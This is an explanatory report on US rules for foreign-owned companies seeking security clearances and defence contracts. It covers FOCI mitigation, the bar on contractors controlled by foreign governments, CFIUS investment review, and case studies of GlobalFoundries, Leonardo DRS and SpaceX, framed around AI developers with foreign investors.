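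To qualify, a company must be a subsidiary in the United States, and its ultimate parent and every parent in between must be located in the "national technology and industrial base". This legal term refers to the defence and dual-use industries of specific countries. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists them as the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. Canada was included from the start, and Congress added the United Kingdom and Australia in the act for 2017 and New Zealand in the act for 2023. Because section 842 refers to the list without naming the countries, New Zealand's addition automatically widened the exemption.

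The exemption does not cover owners from the Gulf states, Japan or Singapore, only because Congress has not put their countries on the list. Officials do not weigh how friendly a country is or how well it protects secrets. A British corporation that bought 55% of the imaginary developer could keep its SSA and its minority of the board without a NID, while a Japanese corporation with the same stake and agreement would need one. Japan's alliance with the United States might help the Japanese corporation get a favourable finding, but would not excuse it from the process.

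The five countries are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, which is some reason to treat their companies differently. But Congress created the industrial base largely to secure military supplies and integrate defence production, and it could add a country for industrial reasons that have little to do with protecting intelligence. The act for 2026 orders a study of whether to include Israel. If Congress added Israel, Israeli parent companies would gain the exemption too.

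A Gulf fund could not obtain the exemption by owning the developer through a British company, because the ultimate parent would still be in the Gulf. A British parent that held its shares through a Singaporean subsidiary would also fail the test, because the intermediate parent would be outside the listed countries, but it could presumably fix this by reorganising its holdings. If a Gulf fund held a small stake beside a British majority owner, the exemption would probably still apply, because a small investor is not ordinarily a parent company. DCSA would still have to deal with the fund's influence.

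An exempt company still needs an SSA, and the exemption does not entitle it to any particular classified information. Agency heads can still refuse access, so ODNI could withhold SCI from a British-owned developer. The NISPOM also allows the responsible agency to issue guidance excusing companies under SSAs from NIDs for one or more categories "under certain conditions". That wording might allow exemptions for companies with owners from other countries, but a Japanese or Gulf owner should not count on it.

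The 2018 defence authorisation act also provides a broader exemption. It allows the Secretary of Defense to excuse companies from some of the FOCI requirements themselves, case by case and with the Secretary of State's agreement. This exemption too is open only to companies based in the listed countries.

### The bar on contracts with companies under foreign-government control

A stricter rule, 10 U.S.C. 4874, applies to companies controlled by foreign governments. It prohibits the Defense and Energy Departments from awarding such a company a contract under a national security programme if the work requires access to proscribed information. The rule dates from October 1992 and was section 2536 until 2022.

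The statute covers any organisation that a foreign government "effectively" owns or controls, and each department's secretary decides which companies meet that description. An exception protects companies that a foreign state owned but did not control before 23 October 1992, so it does not help modern AI developers.

Each department has its own more detailed definition. In the Defense Department's contracting rules, the DFARS, *252.209-7002 Disclosure of Ownership or Control by a Foreign Government* (2022) defines a government as having control if it has the power to control the election, appointment or tenure of the company's officers or a majority of its board. The power can be direct or indirect, can come from shares, a contract or the law, and counts even if the government has never used it. The Energy Department's version, *904.7101 Definitions*, is broader because the power to "influence"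 an appointment is enough and because it lists "directors" separately from "a majority" of the board.

Bidders must disclose foreign-government control themselves. The DFARS's *209.104-70 Solicitation provision* requires this disclosure in every Defense Department solicitation for work that needs proscribed information. A subsidiary must trace the government's interest through its parent companies to the top of the ownership chain.

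A state-controlled developer could compete for ordinary Secret work despite the bar. The statute also applies only to the two departments, so it would cover a contract with the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, but not one with the CIA. Its text does not mention subcontracts, so a developer working under a cleared contractor might escape the bar. A developer under an SSA would gain little from this, because it would still need a clearance and, unless exempt, a NID.

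The statute concerns the award of contracts, and it does not automatically cancel an existing contract if a foreign state later buys control of the contractor. The contractor could still lose the use of its clearance, because Volume 2 of the Department of Defense manual requires DCSA to invalidate the clearance if the deal closes before acceptable mitigation is in place.

#### Waivers and proxy agreements

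The secretary of the department awarding the contract can waive the bar if they find that a waiver is "essential" to US national security interests. This test is stricter than the one for a NID, which requires only that access be consistent with those interests. More senior officials also make the decision. The Navy's *5209.104-1 General standards* routes some waiver requests to the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence and others to the Secretary. The statute requires 45 days' notice to Congress for a second kind of waiver, for cleaning up contaminated sites, but not for a national security waiver, so a developer could receive one without any public debate.

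A proxy agreement or voting trust can remove the need for a waiver. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, both can "effectively negate foreign government control", and neither requires a NID. This fits the Defense Department's definition, since the foreign state would no longer choose the directors who appoint the officers. The regulation contains no similar statement about SSAs, so a state-controlled company under an SSA should expect to need both a waiver and a NID.

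### Three state investors

A foreign state that holds 3% of an AI developer, with no right to appoint directors or approve executives, does not control it under either department's definition. A board resolution would normally be enough for the clearance, and the developer would need neither a waiver nor a NID. If the 3% came with a veto over the choice of chief executive, the state could influence the appointment of an officer, which meets the Energy Department's definition. Whether the veto meets the Defense Department's definition is less clear, because the state could block candidates but not install its own.

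A foreign government's right to fill one of nine board seats would not trigger the Defense Department's bar, because one director is not a majority and cannot choose the officers alone. The usual mitigation would be an SCA, which does not restrict access to proscribed information. Read literally, however, the Energy Department's definition covers a government that can appoint even one director, and the developer would then need a waiver from the Secretary of Energy before winning a contract that involved Restricted Data. The department may not read its definition so strictly, but the question matters to a developer that hopes to test its models on nuclear weapons questions. The foreign government could remove the doubt by giving up the seat.

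A state with 55% of the votes could ordinarily elect most of the board, and both departments' definitions would apply. If the state chose to keep a voice in the company through an SSA, the developer would need a waiver for each Defense or Energy contract involving proscribed information, and usually a NID too. Under a proxy agreement, the developer could probably compete for the same contracts without either. Even an Australian state fund would face this choice, because section 842 removes only the NID requirement and leaves the bar on state-controlled companies in place.

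## Investment review and ownership disclosure outside the clearance system

The government can examine a developer's foreign investors even if the developer never seeks a clearance. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that the Treasury chairs, reviews foreign investments for national security risks and can have them undone. Section 847 of the defence authorisation act for 2020 requires many Pentagon contractors to disclose their owners, including those that do only unclassified work, although the Pentagon is still writing the rule to implement this. A developer that passes either review may still be under FOCI.

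### Which investments CFIUS can review

CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign person control of an American business. The committee's definition, in the eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, covers the power to decide important matters such as selling the main assets, entering major contracts, appointing senior managers or setting policy on technical secrets. As with FOCI, an investor can have this power without using it, and no percentage of shares settles the question. The regulation gives examples in which a smaller stake confers control and a larger one doesn't:

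| Foreign stake | Rights that come with it | Control? |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Can terminate the company's significant contracts | Yes |
| 9% | Vetoes over important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
| 13% | One of seven board seats and standard minority protections | No |
| 20% | Two minority protections, and an irrevocable agreement to stay passive | No |

The standard protections let an investor defend the value of its shares without running the company. The investor can block a sale of substantially all the assets or a voluntary bankruptcy, stop the company from making contracts with its majority investors or guaranteeing their debts, buy new shares to avoid dilution, and prevent changes to the rights of its own class of shares. CFIUS judges any other protection case by case.

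CFIUS can also review some investments that do not give the investor control. Its main regulation, in the Federal Register, covers such investments in businesses involved with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor gets access to certain information, certain rights, or a part in substantive decisions. *Legal and National Security Hurdles Facing Sovereign Wealth Fund Investments* (2026), a guide from the law firm Morgan Lewis, gives board representation and access to non-public technical information as examples. An AI developer could be one of these businesses if export controls cover its technology, or if it holds sensitive data such as users' health information.

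The imaginary developer's Japanese shareholder, with 12% and one of nine directors, closely resembles the 13% example and probably would not have control. CFIUS could still review its stake as a non-controlling investment because of the board seat. The two Gulf funds might avoid review because they have no board seats and CFIUS has a separate rule for holdings of 10% or less acquired solely as passive investments. But they could become subject to review if they negotiated a side letter entitling them to technical details of unreleased models.

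CFIUS gives state investors closer attention. It considers whether multiple foreign holders belong to the same state, so the Gulf funds could not count on separate treatment. Most filings are voluntary, but according to The National's *US expects to roll out fast-track foreign investment programme next year* (2026), the parties must file when a foreign state takes a "substantial interest" in a company that works on critical technology. This generally means that a foreign investor acquires at least 25% of the votes and a single foreign state holds at least 49% of that investor. The Gulf funds' holdings are far below this. If a deal would give a foreign government control, CFIUS must conduct its longer investigation unless it first finds that the deal will not harm national security.

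### Why CFIUS approval does not settle FOCI

CFIUS examines a transaction, while DCSA examines a company and everyone abroad who has power over it.

| | CFIUS review | FOCI review |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A foreign investment, usually when the parties file, though CFIUS can start a review itself | A company seeks a clearance, or a cleared company's foreign ties change |
| Main question | Does this transaction threaten national security? | Could a foreign interest's power expose classified information or harm classified work? |
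| Timing | 30 days for a short declaration; 45 days for a full notice, plus up to 45 for an investigation | No set deadline |
| Duration | Normally final once CFIUS approves, though any conditions continue | As long as the company holds its clearance |
| Remedy | Conditions on the deal, or a presidential order to block or reverse it | Mitigation, or denial or loss of the clearance |

CFIUS reviews can run past their original deadlines. According to CFIUS's annual report for 2025, parties withdrew 61 notices and refiled 51 of them, which restarts the deadlines. Most withdrew because CFIUS had found a national security risk and they wanted more time to consider the committee's terms. Government shutdowns also paused the deadlines for a total of more than 120 days that year.

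Once CFIUS approves a deal, the parties receive a "safe harbor", meaning that neither the committee nor the President will normally reopen it. The safe harbor does not bind DCSA. CFIUS can also approve a deal because other laws adequately address the risk, so it might approve an investment partly because it expects DCSA to protect the classified information. In that case, it would be circular for a developer to cite the approval to DCSA as proof of low risk.

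CFIUS may never review much of what concerns DCSA, such as loans, large foreign customers and long computing contracts. DCSA also considers stakes that are too passive for CFIUS to review. The Japanese corporation's single board seat would normally require a security control agreement, even though CFIUS would probably not consider it control.

Under section 117.11(j) of the NISPOM, the CFIUS and DCSA reviews run in parallel. National Law Review's *Foreign Buyers Do Make a Difference* points out that they have different time limits and considerations. A cleared company might therefore have CFIUS's approval and an investor eager to close while DCSA is still negotiating. *Navigating Joint CFIUS and DSS Jurisdiction*, written by the law firm Steptoe about a year after a 2014 rule meant to reduce such delays, still warned of "acute timing problems."

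CFIUS and FOCI remedies overlap more than the two review procedures do. In 2025, CFIUS's conditions included proxy agreements, voting trusts, security committees, separate computer networks and advance approval of foreign visitors, all of which also appear in FOCI agreements. But DCSA does not accept a CFIUS agreement as FOCI mitigation, so a developer that needs both agreements has good reason to negotiate them together. Otherwise it could end up with two security committees and two sets of rules for the same investor.

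### The forced sale of a stake in Rain AI

Unlike DCSA, CFIUS can make an investor give up shares in a company that does no classified work. According to Bloomberg News' *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* (2023), the Biden administration forced Prosperity7, a $1 billion venture fund belonging to the Saudi state oil company Aramco, to sell its shares in Rain AI. Rain was a Silicon Valley start-up designing AI chips modelled on the brain, and OpenAI's Sam Altman was an early investor.

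Prosperity7 was a lead investor in a $25 million round in 2022. CFIUS reviewed the deal and, sometime in the year before Bloomberg's November 2023 article, told the fund to unwind it. The fund sold its stake to Grep VC, an American investment firm. Bloomberg based its account of the review on unnamed sources. The companies did not respond to its questions, and CFIUS declined to comment.

The President must announce any order that blocks or reverses a deal, and Bloomberg does not mention one, so the fund probably sold under pressure from CFIUS before the case reached the President. The size of the fund's stake, its rights and CFIUS's reasoning are not public. Bloomberg places the sale in the context of American worries about Gulf funds' ties to China, where Aramco had invested billions of dollars in energy. That explanation is plausible, but the case does not show whether a passive Saudi stake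 would have survived review.

It does show that a small round at a young company can attract CFIUS's attention, and that CFIUS can still act after the deal closes. If Rain had instead applied for a facility clearance, DCSA could have demanded limits on the fund's influence or refused the clearance, but it could not have ordered the fund to sell.

### Easier approval for investors from allied countries

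American policy towards such funds has since become more welcoming. In February 2025 the White House issued the America First Investment Policy, which promised a "fast track" for investors from allied and partner countries. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the policy expressly includes sovereign wealth funds and investments in advanced technology, provided the investors do not partner with US adversaries. A Gulf fund with large Chinese partnerships might therefore gain little from the fast track.

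The Treasury began testing the fast track, the Known Investor Program, in May 2025. Frequent filers complete a long questionnaire before they have a deal to submit, so that CFIUS can concentrate on the terms when a deal arrives. The proposed criteria concern an investor's history with CFIUS and ties to sanctioned parties and adversary countries. They do not limit the programme to named countries, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026).

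In September 2026 Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official responsible for investment security, told The National that the programme was still a pilot and should start early in 2027. The programme will not formally change CFIUS's timetable, and CFIUS says on its website that its jurisdiction and legal process will not change either. The likely benefit is therefore fewer questions and earlier answers within the existing limits.

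Knowing the investor well may not be enough, because money invested through a company in an allied country can originate elsewhere. CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS* gives the example of a German drug company that wanted to buy another German firm with American operations. CFIUS flagged the deal because the buyer was a subsidiary of a Chinese investment firm.

The 2025 policy also aims to end mitigation agreements that bind a company indefinitely. *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Dechert, describes this as a goal for investments from foreign-adversary countries, so Japanese or Gulf investors may still get agreements with no end date. The share of full notices that CFIUS cleared with mitigation fell from about 14% in 2022 and 15% in 2023 to 8% in 2024 and 7% in 2025. Dechert points out that the fall began before the current administration and that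 the figures don't show the policy caused it.

CFIUS had 234 agreements and sets of conditions to monitor at the end of 2025. Wiley's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the committee cut its compliance visits by nearly half that year and disclosed no civil penalties.

The fast track applies only to CFIUS filings, so it does not relax FOCI review. A Gulf fund could become a known investor and buy its shares quickly, but the developer could still face months of negotiation with DCSA.

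### Ownership disclosure for unclassified contracts

Until now, DCSA has examined foreign influence mainly at companies that hold or seek clearances. Section 847 would extend this to current and prospective Defense Department contractors and subcontractors at every level, if their contracts are worth more than $5 million. They would have to tell DCSA who their beneficial owners are (the people or entities that ultimately own them) and whether they are under FOCI, and keep this information up to date. Contracts for commercial products and services are exempt unless a senior Pentagon official decides that a particular contract poses a risk because of sensitive data, systems or processes.

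The Pentagon published its proposed rule in the Federal Register on 7 May 2026. Before bidding, a company would file the SF 328, the form clearance applicants also use, in DCSA's computer system. Contracting officers could not award, modify or extend a covered contract unless the system listed the company as eligible. This listing would not give the company a facility clearance or access to classified information.

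A company whose foreign ties posed a manageable risk would have to accept the department's mitigation terms when it won the contract and carry them out within 90 days. That is a short deadline, since DCSA said in 2020 that clearing a company under FOCI took about a year on average, although an unclassified contract may need simpler measures. The contractor would have three business days to report a foreign owner's name if a later change in ownership might put it under FOCI. A developer still raising money would need to know its investors' identities well before a funding round closed.

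#### The estimate of 38,000 companies

The department estimates that the rule could affect 37,740 companies, 57% of them small businesses. It started with the 3,774 companies that won relevant awards in an average year and assumed two bidders and five subcontractors for each. It then multiplied the three numbers, which appears to count the losing bidders' subcontractors but not the bidders themselves. Counting all 7,548 bidders but only the winners' 18,870 subcontractors would give about 26,400. The estimate also assumes that the rule will not apply to any purely commercial contracts, because the department cannot predict how many its senior official will include.

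Even the lower figure would be a large increase for DCSA. Holland & Knight reported in June 2026 that the agency's annual FOCI caseload would rise from roughly 2,000 to 41,000. DCSA already misses most of its required inspections of cleared companies, so unless it gets many more staff, clearance applicants could wait behind contractors that do no classified work.

#### Objections and current status

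Contract lawyers and industry groups told the Pentagon that the proposal could delay purchases and that its commercial exemption was unclear, according to Law360's *DOD Urged To Clarify Foreign Owner Rule For Contract Bidders*. CODSIA (2026), a coalition of defence and technology trade associations, argued that the review should identify and reduce risks without excluding companies with lawful foreign investment or allied owners. The proposal does not exclude them outright, but the concern is reasonable because a contracting officer who needs a product quickly might well prefer a bidder with no foreign owners to one waiting for DCSA.

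The Pentagon received 36 comments before the 6 July 2026 deadline. No final rule has publicly appeared since then, so the disclosure requirements remain a proposal.

#### Ordinary commercial access to an AI model

An AI developer that sold the Pentagon the same model access it sells to other customers would probably not have to disclose its owners under the proposed rule. The rule would not cover contracts worth $5 million or less, and a larger contract would normally qualify for the commercial exemption.

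The exemption is less secure for AI than for most commercial products. A chatbot subscription for drafting routine letters might cause no concern, but the same subscription could involve sensitive data if staff used it to analyse personnel records or plan supply movements. The senior official could then bring the contract under the rule. The Pentagon has not yet named this official or explained how companies would learn of a decision.

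It is also unclear whether the commercial exemption covers developers that sell through another contractor. The proposed clause requires contractors to include its terms in subcontracts above $5 million, but that requirement does not repeat the exemption found elsewhere in the rule. A defence contractor buying $6 million of standard model access might therefore demand the developer's SF 328. A developer that built a custom model for a military system would have a weaker claim to the exemption and should expect to disclose its foreign owners.

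## How mitigation has worked for foreign-owned technology and defence companies

Several important American contractors do classified work despite foreign investment. An Abu Dhabi government fund owns most of GlobalFoundries, which makes chips for defence customers. Leonardo DRS makes military electronics, and the Italian state is a large shareholder in its Italian parent. SpaceX builds spy satellites and has had indirect investors with addresses in China, Russia and Qatar.

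All three companies have discussed their clearances in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies write these filings partly to warn shareholders of business risks, so the filings are better evidence that a clearance or agreement exists than of how well it works.

| Company | Foreign holders | Mitigation | Government work | Publicly known problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | Mubadala of Abu Dhabi, 81% at the end of 2025 | FOCI agreements | Chips for national security systems | Past investigations, without details |
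| Leonardo DRS | Leonardo of Italy, about 72% | Proxy agreement | Sensors, radars, electronic warfare and surveillance | None in the filing on its agreement |
| SpaceX | Many small investors | Not publicly known | Rocket launches and satellites | Doubts about who its investors were and what they could learn |

### GlobalFoundries

GlobalFoundries is the closest of these precedents to an AI developer under a Gulf state's control. Its majority shareholder, Mubadala, is a sovereign wealth fund owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. The fund owned 81.0% of GlobalFoundries at the end of 2025, according to *Mubadala* (2026), a research page that quotes the company's annual report. It probably owns less now, because it sold about $1.8 billion of shares in May 2026 (Cleary Gottlieb, *Mubadala Technology Investment Company in Sale of GlobalFoundries Shares for $1.8 Billion*, 2026).

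GlobalFoundries warns in its annual report for 2025 (*Form 20-F*) that it could lose its security clearance and some government business if it fails to comply with its FOCI agreements. The warning confirms that the company has both a clearance and mitigation, but the company does not identify the type of agreement there.

The type of mitigation agreement matters because Abu Dhabi controls GlobalFoundries. The company would normally need a waiver for Defense and Energy Department contracts that require proscribed information, which includes Top Secret, if it had a special security agreement (SSA), but probably not if it had a proxy agreement. Outsiders can therefore conclude that GlobalFoundries is allowed to handle some classified information, but they cannot tell whether that includes Top Secret.

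The listed company's head office is in Malta, New York, but it is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, so an American subsidiary presumably holds the clearance.

Mubadala's control of GlobalFoundries has not stopped defence contractors or the government from relying on the company. In June 2023 Lockheed Martin (2023) announced a collaboration with GlobalFoundries to strengthen the domestic supply of chips for national security systems. In November 2024 the Commerce Department agreed to provide up to $1.5 billion towards the company's factories in New York and Vermont, and added $75 million two months later. The funding agreement restricts some changes of control, as well as joint research, technology licensing and factory expansion in certain countries. These conditions supplement FOCI mitigation by giving the government a second way to limit what the company does with its technology.

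The government had a strong reason to accept a foreign owner in this case because it wanted more chips made in the United States and few companies could make them. An AI developer with several American competitors might have less bargaining power.

There is little record of failures. GlobalFoundries acknowledges that it has faced investigations or other action after security events involving sensitive, export-controlled products, and notes that such events may be unintentional. The passage gives no dates and does not connect any event to Mubadala, so it reveals little about whether the FOCI agreements worked.

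### Leonardo DRS

Leonardo DRS is the best-documented precedent because it has published its proxy agreement. According to Leonardo DRS's *Form 8-K* (2025), the Italian defence group Leonardo owns about 72% of the company through an American holding company, Leonardo US. The remaining shares trade on Nasdaq. Italy's finance ministry owns about 30% of Leonardo, which gives the Italian state an indirect interest of about 22% in Leonardo DRS.

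Despite this, the company sells the US government some of its more sensitive equipment, including electronic warfare systems, lasers, radars, and intelligence and surveillance systems. The proxy agreement makes this possible because it takes away the owner's voting rights without restricting the company's access to classified information.

The terms took years to settle. Law Insider has an earlier version of the agreement from when the company and Leonardo US were considering a stock-market listing. In February 2021 the parties signed a letter that let the company operate under an interim agreement until the Defense Department approved a final one, which took effect on 1 March 2025. DCSA can evidently let an established contractor work under interim terms for years, but a company seeking its first clearance shouldn't count on the same treatment.

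The final agreement differs from DCSA's template in several ways, some of which favour the owner:

| Subject | DCSA's template | Leonardo DRS agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Number of proxy holders | At least three | At least five |
| Replacing a proxy holder | The remaining proxy holders nominate a successor, whom the owner can veto | Leonardo US appoints a successor, whom DCSA must approve |
| Other directors | Proxy holders appoint them | Proxy holders select the chief executive and up to three others, drawing on candidates Leonardo US proposes |

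A candidate with past or present ties to Leonardo needs DCSA's approval if those ties would disqualify the candidate as an independent director. The company and Leonardo US can agree to enlarge the board, but the proxy holders must always have at least half the seats.

The 2025 agreement also lets Leonardo US reappoint a proxy holder without DCSA's approval if the holder has served continuously. This is convenient for the company, but it gives a proxy holder who wants another three-year term a reason to stay on good terms with the owner.

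Other provisions limit that pressure. Nobody can reduce a proxy holder's pay during their tenure. Leonardo US can dismiss a proxy holder for gross negligence or wilful misconduct after giving DCSA 20 days' notice. If DCSA approves, it can also dismiss one for breaking the agreement, which includes failing to protect Leonardo US's legitimate economic interests.

The filing mentions no breach of the agreement, but this is only weak evidence of success, because the company published the filing to announce the new terms and had no reason to list past violations. The case does show that a foreign group with a large state shareholder can own most of a contractor that does sensitive work, if the group gives up most of its power over the business.

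### SpaceX

SpaceX is a different case because Elon Musk, an American citizen, controls it. Its known foreign investors held small stakes, and the controversy is about who they were and what they could learn.

SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its stock-market listing in June 2026, confirms that some of its government contracts require facility clearances. About a fifth of its 2025 revenue came from federal agencies. That year it flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy launches in the military's national security launch programme, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). It would therefore have been very hard for the government to do without SpaceX if DCSA had suspended its clearance.

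#### The investors

Most of what is publicly known about SpaceX's foreign investors comes from a Delaware lawsuit involving Iqbaljit Kahlon, whose firm, Tomales Bay Capital, bought SpaceX shares and sold interests in them to others. In testimony that ProPublica reported in March 2025, SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, said the company had no formal policy on investors from countries the government considers adversaries, but had "preferences that kind of feel like a policy". He said he asked fund managers to avoid Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean owners, who could make government contracts harder to win.

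Other testimony suggested a looser approach. Witnesses said SpaceX accepted Chinese money if it came through the Cayman Islands or another offshore centre. ProPublica reported in October 2025 that Kahlon had also testified that some Chinese investors owned SpaceX shares directly. He did not name them or say how much they owned.

In June 2026, ProPublica obtained a list of investors in Kahlon's funds. At least a dozen had addresses in mainland China, Hong Kong or Russia and had invested between $800,000 and $40 million each from 2018 to 2021. One entity, which invested $15 million, belonged to the co-founder of a Beijing venture capital firm that has backed some of SpaceX's Chinese competitors. The firm says he is a Singaporean citizen living in Singapore and received no confidential information about SpaceX. ProPublica found no evidence that he did anything improper.

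The list also includes about $48 million from funds affiliated with Bracket Capital, an investment firm with an office in Qatar. Kahlon told SpaceX in an email that Bracket had money from the Qatari royal family, but the records do not show whether the family's money went into these investments. Other investors on the list are shell companies whose ultimate owners remain hidden.

#### How the investments would fare under the FOCI rules

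The largest investment in the group with Chinese and Russian addresses, $40 million, would have bought about 0.12% of SpaceX at its 2019 valuation of $33.3 billion. A dozen investments of that size would have bought about 1.4%. The investors owned interests in a fund that held the shares, so they would not ordinarily have had votes in SpaceX. Unless they had other rights, they could hardly have directed its decisions.

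Access to information is a more serious concern. In 2021 Kahlon promised a Shanghai company quarterly updates on SpaceX's business, visits to SpaceX and interviews with its chief financial officer. The company sent him $50 million, but SpaceX had the deal cancelled after the plan became public. A lawyer for Tomales Bay says its investors received no information about SpaceX beyond fund accounts and valuations. He also says that most, if not all, of the listed investors are not citizens of an adversary country, and that some merely have mailing addresses in China or Russia.

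If SpaceX itself had agreed to give an investor such access, it would have had to consider disclosing the arrangement on its SF 328, however small the investor's stake. A promise by a middleman is harder to deal with because the company may not know about it. Offshore vehicles cause a similar difficulty, because a company cannot accurately add up its holders from one country if it does not know who is behind the funds on its shareholder list.

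#### The senators' questions

In a letter dated 5 February 2026, Democratic senators Warren and Kim (2026) asked the defence secretary whether SpaceX was subject to FOCI mitigation, whether the department had ever carried out a FOCI review of the company, what DCSA had done about SpaceX's foreign investors, and whether the department had consulted CFIUS. They requested answers by 20 February. The senators acknowledged that the size of the Chinese holdings was not public and that nothing indicated the investors had gained influence over the company's governance.

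The letter came days after SpaceX announced its acquisition of the AI developer xAI, which had foreign investors of its own. ProPublica's June article on the investor list does not mention a reply. It reports that SpaceX barred investors in China and Hong Kong from buying shares in its stock-market listing, citing "regulatory and compliance risks".

SpaceX therefore shows that a cleared company can have small foreign investors, including some with Chinese addresses. It is much weaker evidence that DCSA examined those investors and judged them acceptable. DCSA may have done so without publicising it, required a board resolution, or never known who some of them were.

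### How closely DCSA supervises cleared companies

GAO's April 2026 audit provides the most detailed recent figures on DCSA's supervision:

| Measure | Fiscal year 2025 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Security reviews completed | 4,634 | 4,692 in 2024; 3,618 in 2023 |
| Security violations | 815 | DCSA and the companies had closed 576 by September 2025 |
| Open vulnerabilities | 1,032 | 78% had been open for 90 days or less |
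| Industrial security staff | 479 | 403 in 2024 |
| Spending | $163.2 million | $139.0 million in 2024 |

A violation is a failure to follow the rules that could reasonably lead to the loss or compromise of classified information. Companies report most violations themselves, and most involve "data spills", in which classified information ends up on an unclassified system. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit. The most common kinds of vulnerability concerned companies' security procedures, staff training, and decisions about which employees may see classified information.

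DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities and generally has to review them every 12 or 18 months. In 2023 it told the Pentagon it had the resources for only 25 to 30% of the required oversight. Other agency documents from the same period put its coverage at 40% and the share of required reviews it completed at about a third.

Coverage has probably improved since then. DCSA was responsible for reviewing 9,611 facilities in fiscal year 2023. If that number has not changed, the 4,634 reviews in 2025 would equal about 48% of facilities, close to the share that Jones reports.

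Late security reviews appear to make security worse. DCSA officials told GAO that they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for every year a review is late. DCSA has an interest in this estimate because it was asking for more staff, but its regional employees gave similar accounts in 10 of the 12 focus groups GAO held.

DCSA's preferred solution was to hire 436 more field staff over several years, when its whole industrial security workforce numbered 394. By September 2025, the Pentagon office that supervises DCSA had not adopted this plan or either of two cheaper ones. Officials there said DCSA had not provided enough data or tied its request closely enough to policy requirements. The workforce grew by 76 in fiscal year 2025. Headquarters gained 42 people, partly to prepare for the wider vetting of contractors that Congress has ordered, while the field staff, who carry out most of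 the reviews, gained only 36.

#### Reviews of companies under foreign influence

Companies under FOCI may receive more attention than these averages suggest. Under DCSA's guidance for 2024, a FOCI facility is a key risk if it has gone more than 18 months without a review, compared with three years for a facility with a Secret clearance. DCSA has also assigned about 5,000 simpler facilities to a national centre that works largely remotely, but regional staff still handle companies under FOCI. This probably benefits those companies, because participants in all 12 focus groups criticised the centre, many of them for having too few staff.

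Officials in DCSA's Mid-Atlantic region, one of four, said it has about 45% of the agency's FOCI facilities. A staff shortage there would therefore weaken the supervision of foreign-owned companies much more than a national average would show. DCSA also gives its regional offices few tools for analysing their own cases, and GAO recommended better ones.

#### The replacement data system

DCSA records clearances, ownership changes and review results in a computer system that its staff find slow, often unavailable and hard to search. Industry representatives told GAO that approval of a reported change, such as a new owner, can take a year, and that a company can submit only one change at a time. A company that closed two funding rounds in a year might therefore have to wait for approval of the first change before submitting the second. DCSA's record of its ownership could be badly out of date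 even if the company had reported each change as soon as it could.

DCSA began developing a replacement system in April 2024 and planned to introduce the first part, which covers FOCI vetting, in early 2026. The part that will replace the core clearance records is not due until fiscal year 2028. GAO found that DCSA had written the system's requirements without consulting its regional staff, the military departments or industry, and warned that the new system could have the same faults as the old one. The Defense Department agreed to consult users throughout development but did not explain how.

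### Why these figures do not measure mitigation

The audit's published totals do not separate companies under FOCI mitigation from other cleared companies, so the 815 violations could include very few at foreign-owned companies or a great many. To judge whether mitigation works, a researcher would need at least the violation rates at mitigated companies and at American-owned companies of similar size doing similar work.

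Even that comparison would be hard to interpret. A company under a proxy agreement has a security committee and records of its contacts with the owner, so it may notice and report mistakes that another company would miss. A high rate of violations could therefore reflect good supervision, while a low rate could mean either that the company was careful or that DCSA had not visited for three years.

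The most important failures are the least likely to become public. If a foreign owner used its position to obtain classified information, the government might not discover it for years, and might classify the case when it did. The three companies described here all kept their clearances and had reason to mention them to investors, so they are not a random sample. A company that DCSA turned down because of its owners might never have disclosed the application.

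The three cases show that mitigation can let foreign-owned companies do valuable classified work for long periods. No public evidence from these cases shows that an owner used its position to obtain classified information, but how often mitigation prevents harm is unknown.

### Hacking, recruited insiders and commercial pressure

FOCI agreements have a narrow purpose. The one for Leonardo DRS is meant to prevent its Italian parent from gaining unauthorised access to classified and export-controlled information, or influence that could compromise classified information or harm classified work. A reasonable criticism is that the agreements deal mainly with an owner's lawful power through votes, directors and contracts. A foreign intelligence service does not need shares to hack a company or recruit one of its engineers. A state can also put pressure on a company as a customer or regulator without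 owning any of it.

These other threats are common. GAO reports that in 2023 DCSA identified thousands of incidents that probably involved foreign attempts to obtain classified information or technology from industry. GAO's list of threats to industry includes cyberattacks, insiders, supply-chain disruption and the exploitation of business relationships.

Defenders of the system can reply that other rules cover those threats. Every cleared company, whoever owns it, must run an insider threat programme and report suspicious contacts. DCSA specialists must authorise any computer system a contractor uses for classified information, and they inspect it afterwards. A FOCI agreement therefore only has to deal with the additional risk from the foreign owner.

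This reply describes the rules convincingly, but companies do not always follow them well. Participants in half of GAO's focus groups said many insider threat programmes were ineffective. One participant described a five-person company that summed up its programme as "we look at each other and that's it". DCSA's records also showed 111 open vulnerabilities in information system security.

The rules on classified computer systems also do not cover a company's ordinary network. Government contracts may impose separate cybersecurity requirements on that network, as they do for GlobalFoundries. But a company could protect its classified systems very well and still lose its most valuable commercial secrets from an unclassified server.

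Commercial pressure is probably the hardest of these threats to regulate. GlobalFoundries reports a "material amount" of direct business in China, which could give Chinese customers or officials some leverage over the company no matter what agreement binds Mubadala. DCSA can require a company to reduce such dependence, but a large manufacturer can't replace a major market quickly.

SpaceX is a less familiar case. Warren and Kim also raised Musk's business interests in China, where his car company, Tesla, builds many of its vehicles. Neither Musk nor Tesla is a foreign interest, so there are no foreign votes for a proxy holder to take over. DCSA could still consider the matter under the catch-all FOCI factor. Officials can also limit what a particular person sees, as President Trump reportedly did in 2025 when he kept Musk out of a classified Pentagon briefing on China because of Musk's business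 there.

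## How the rules apply to AI developers with foreign investors

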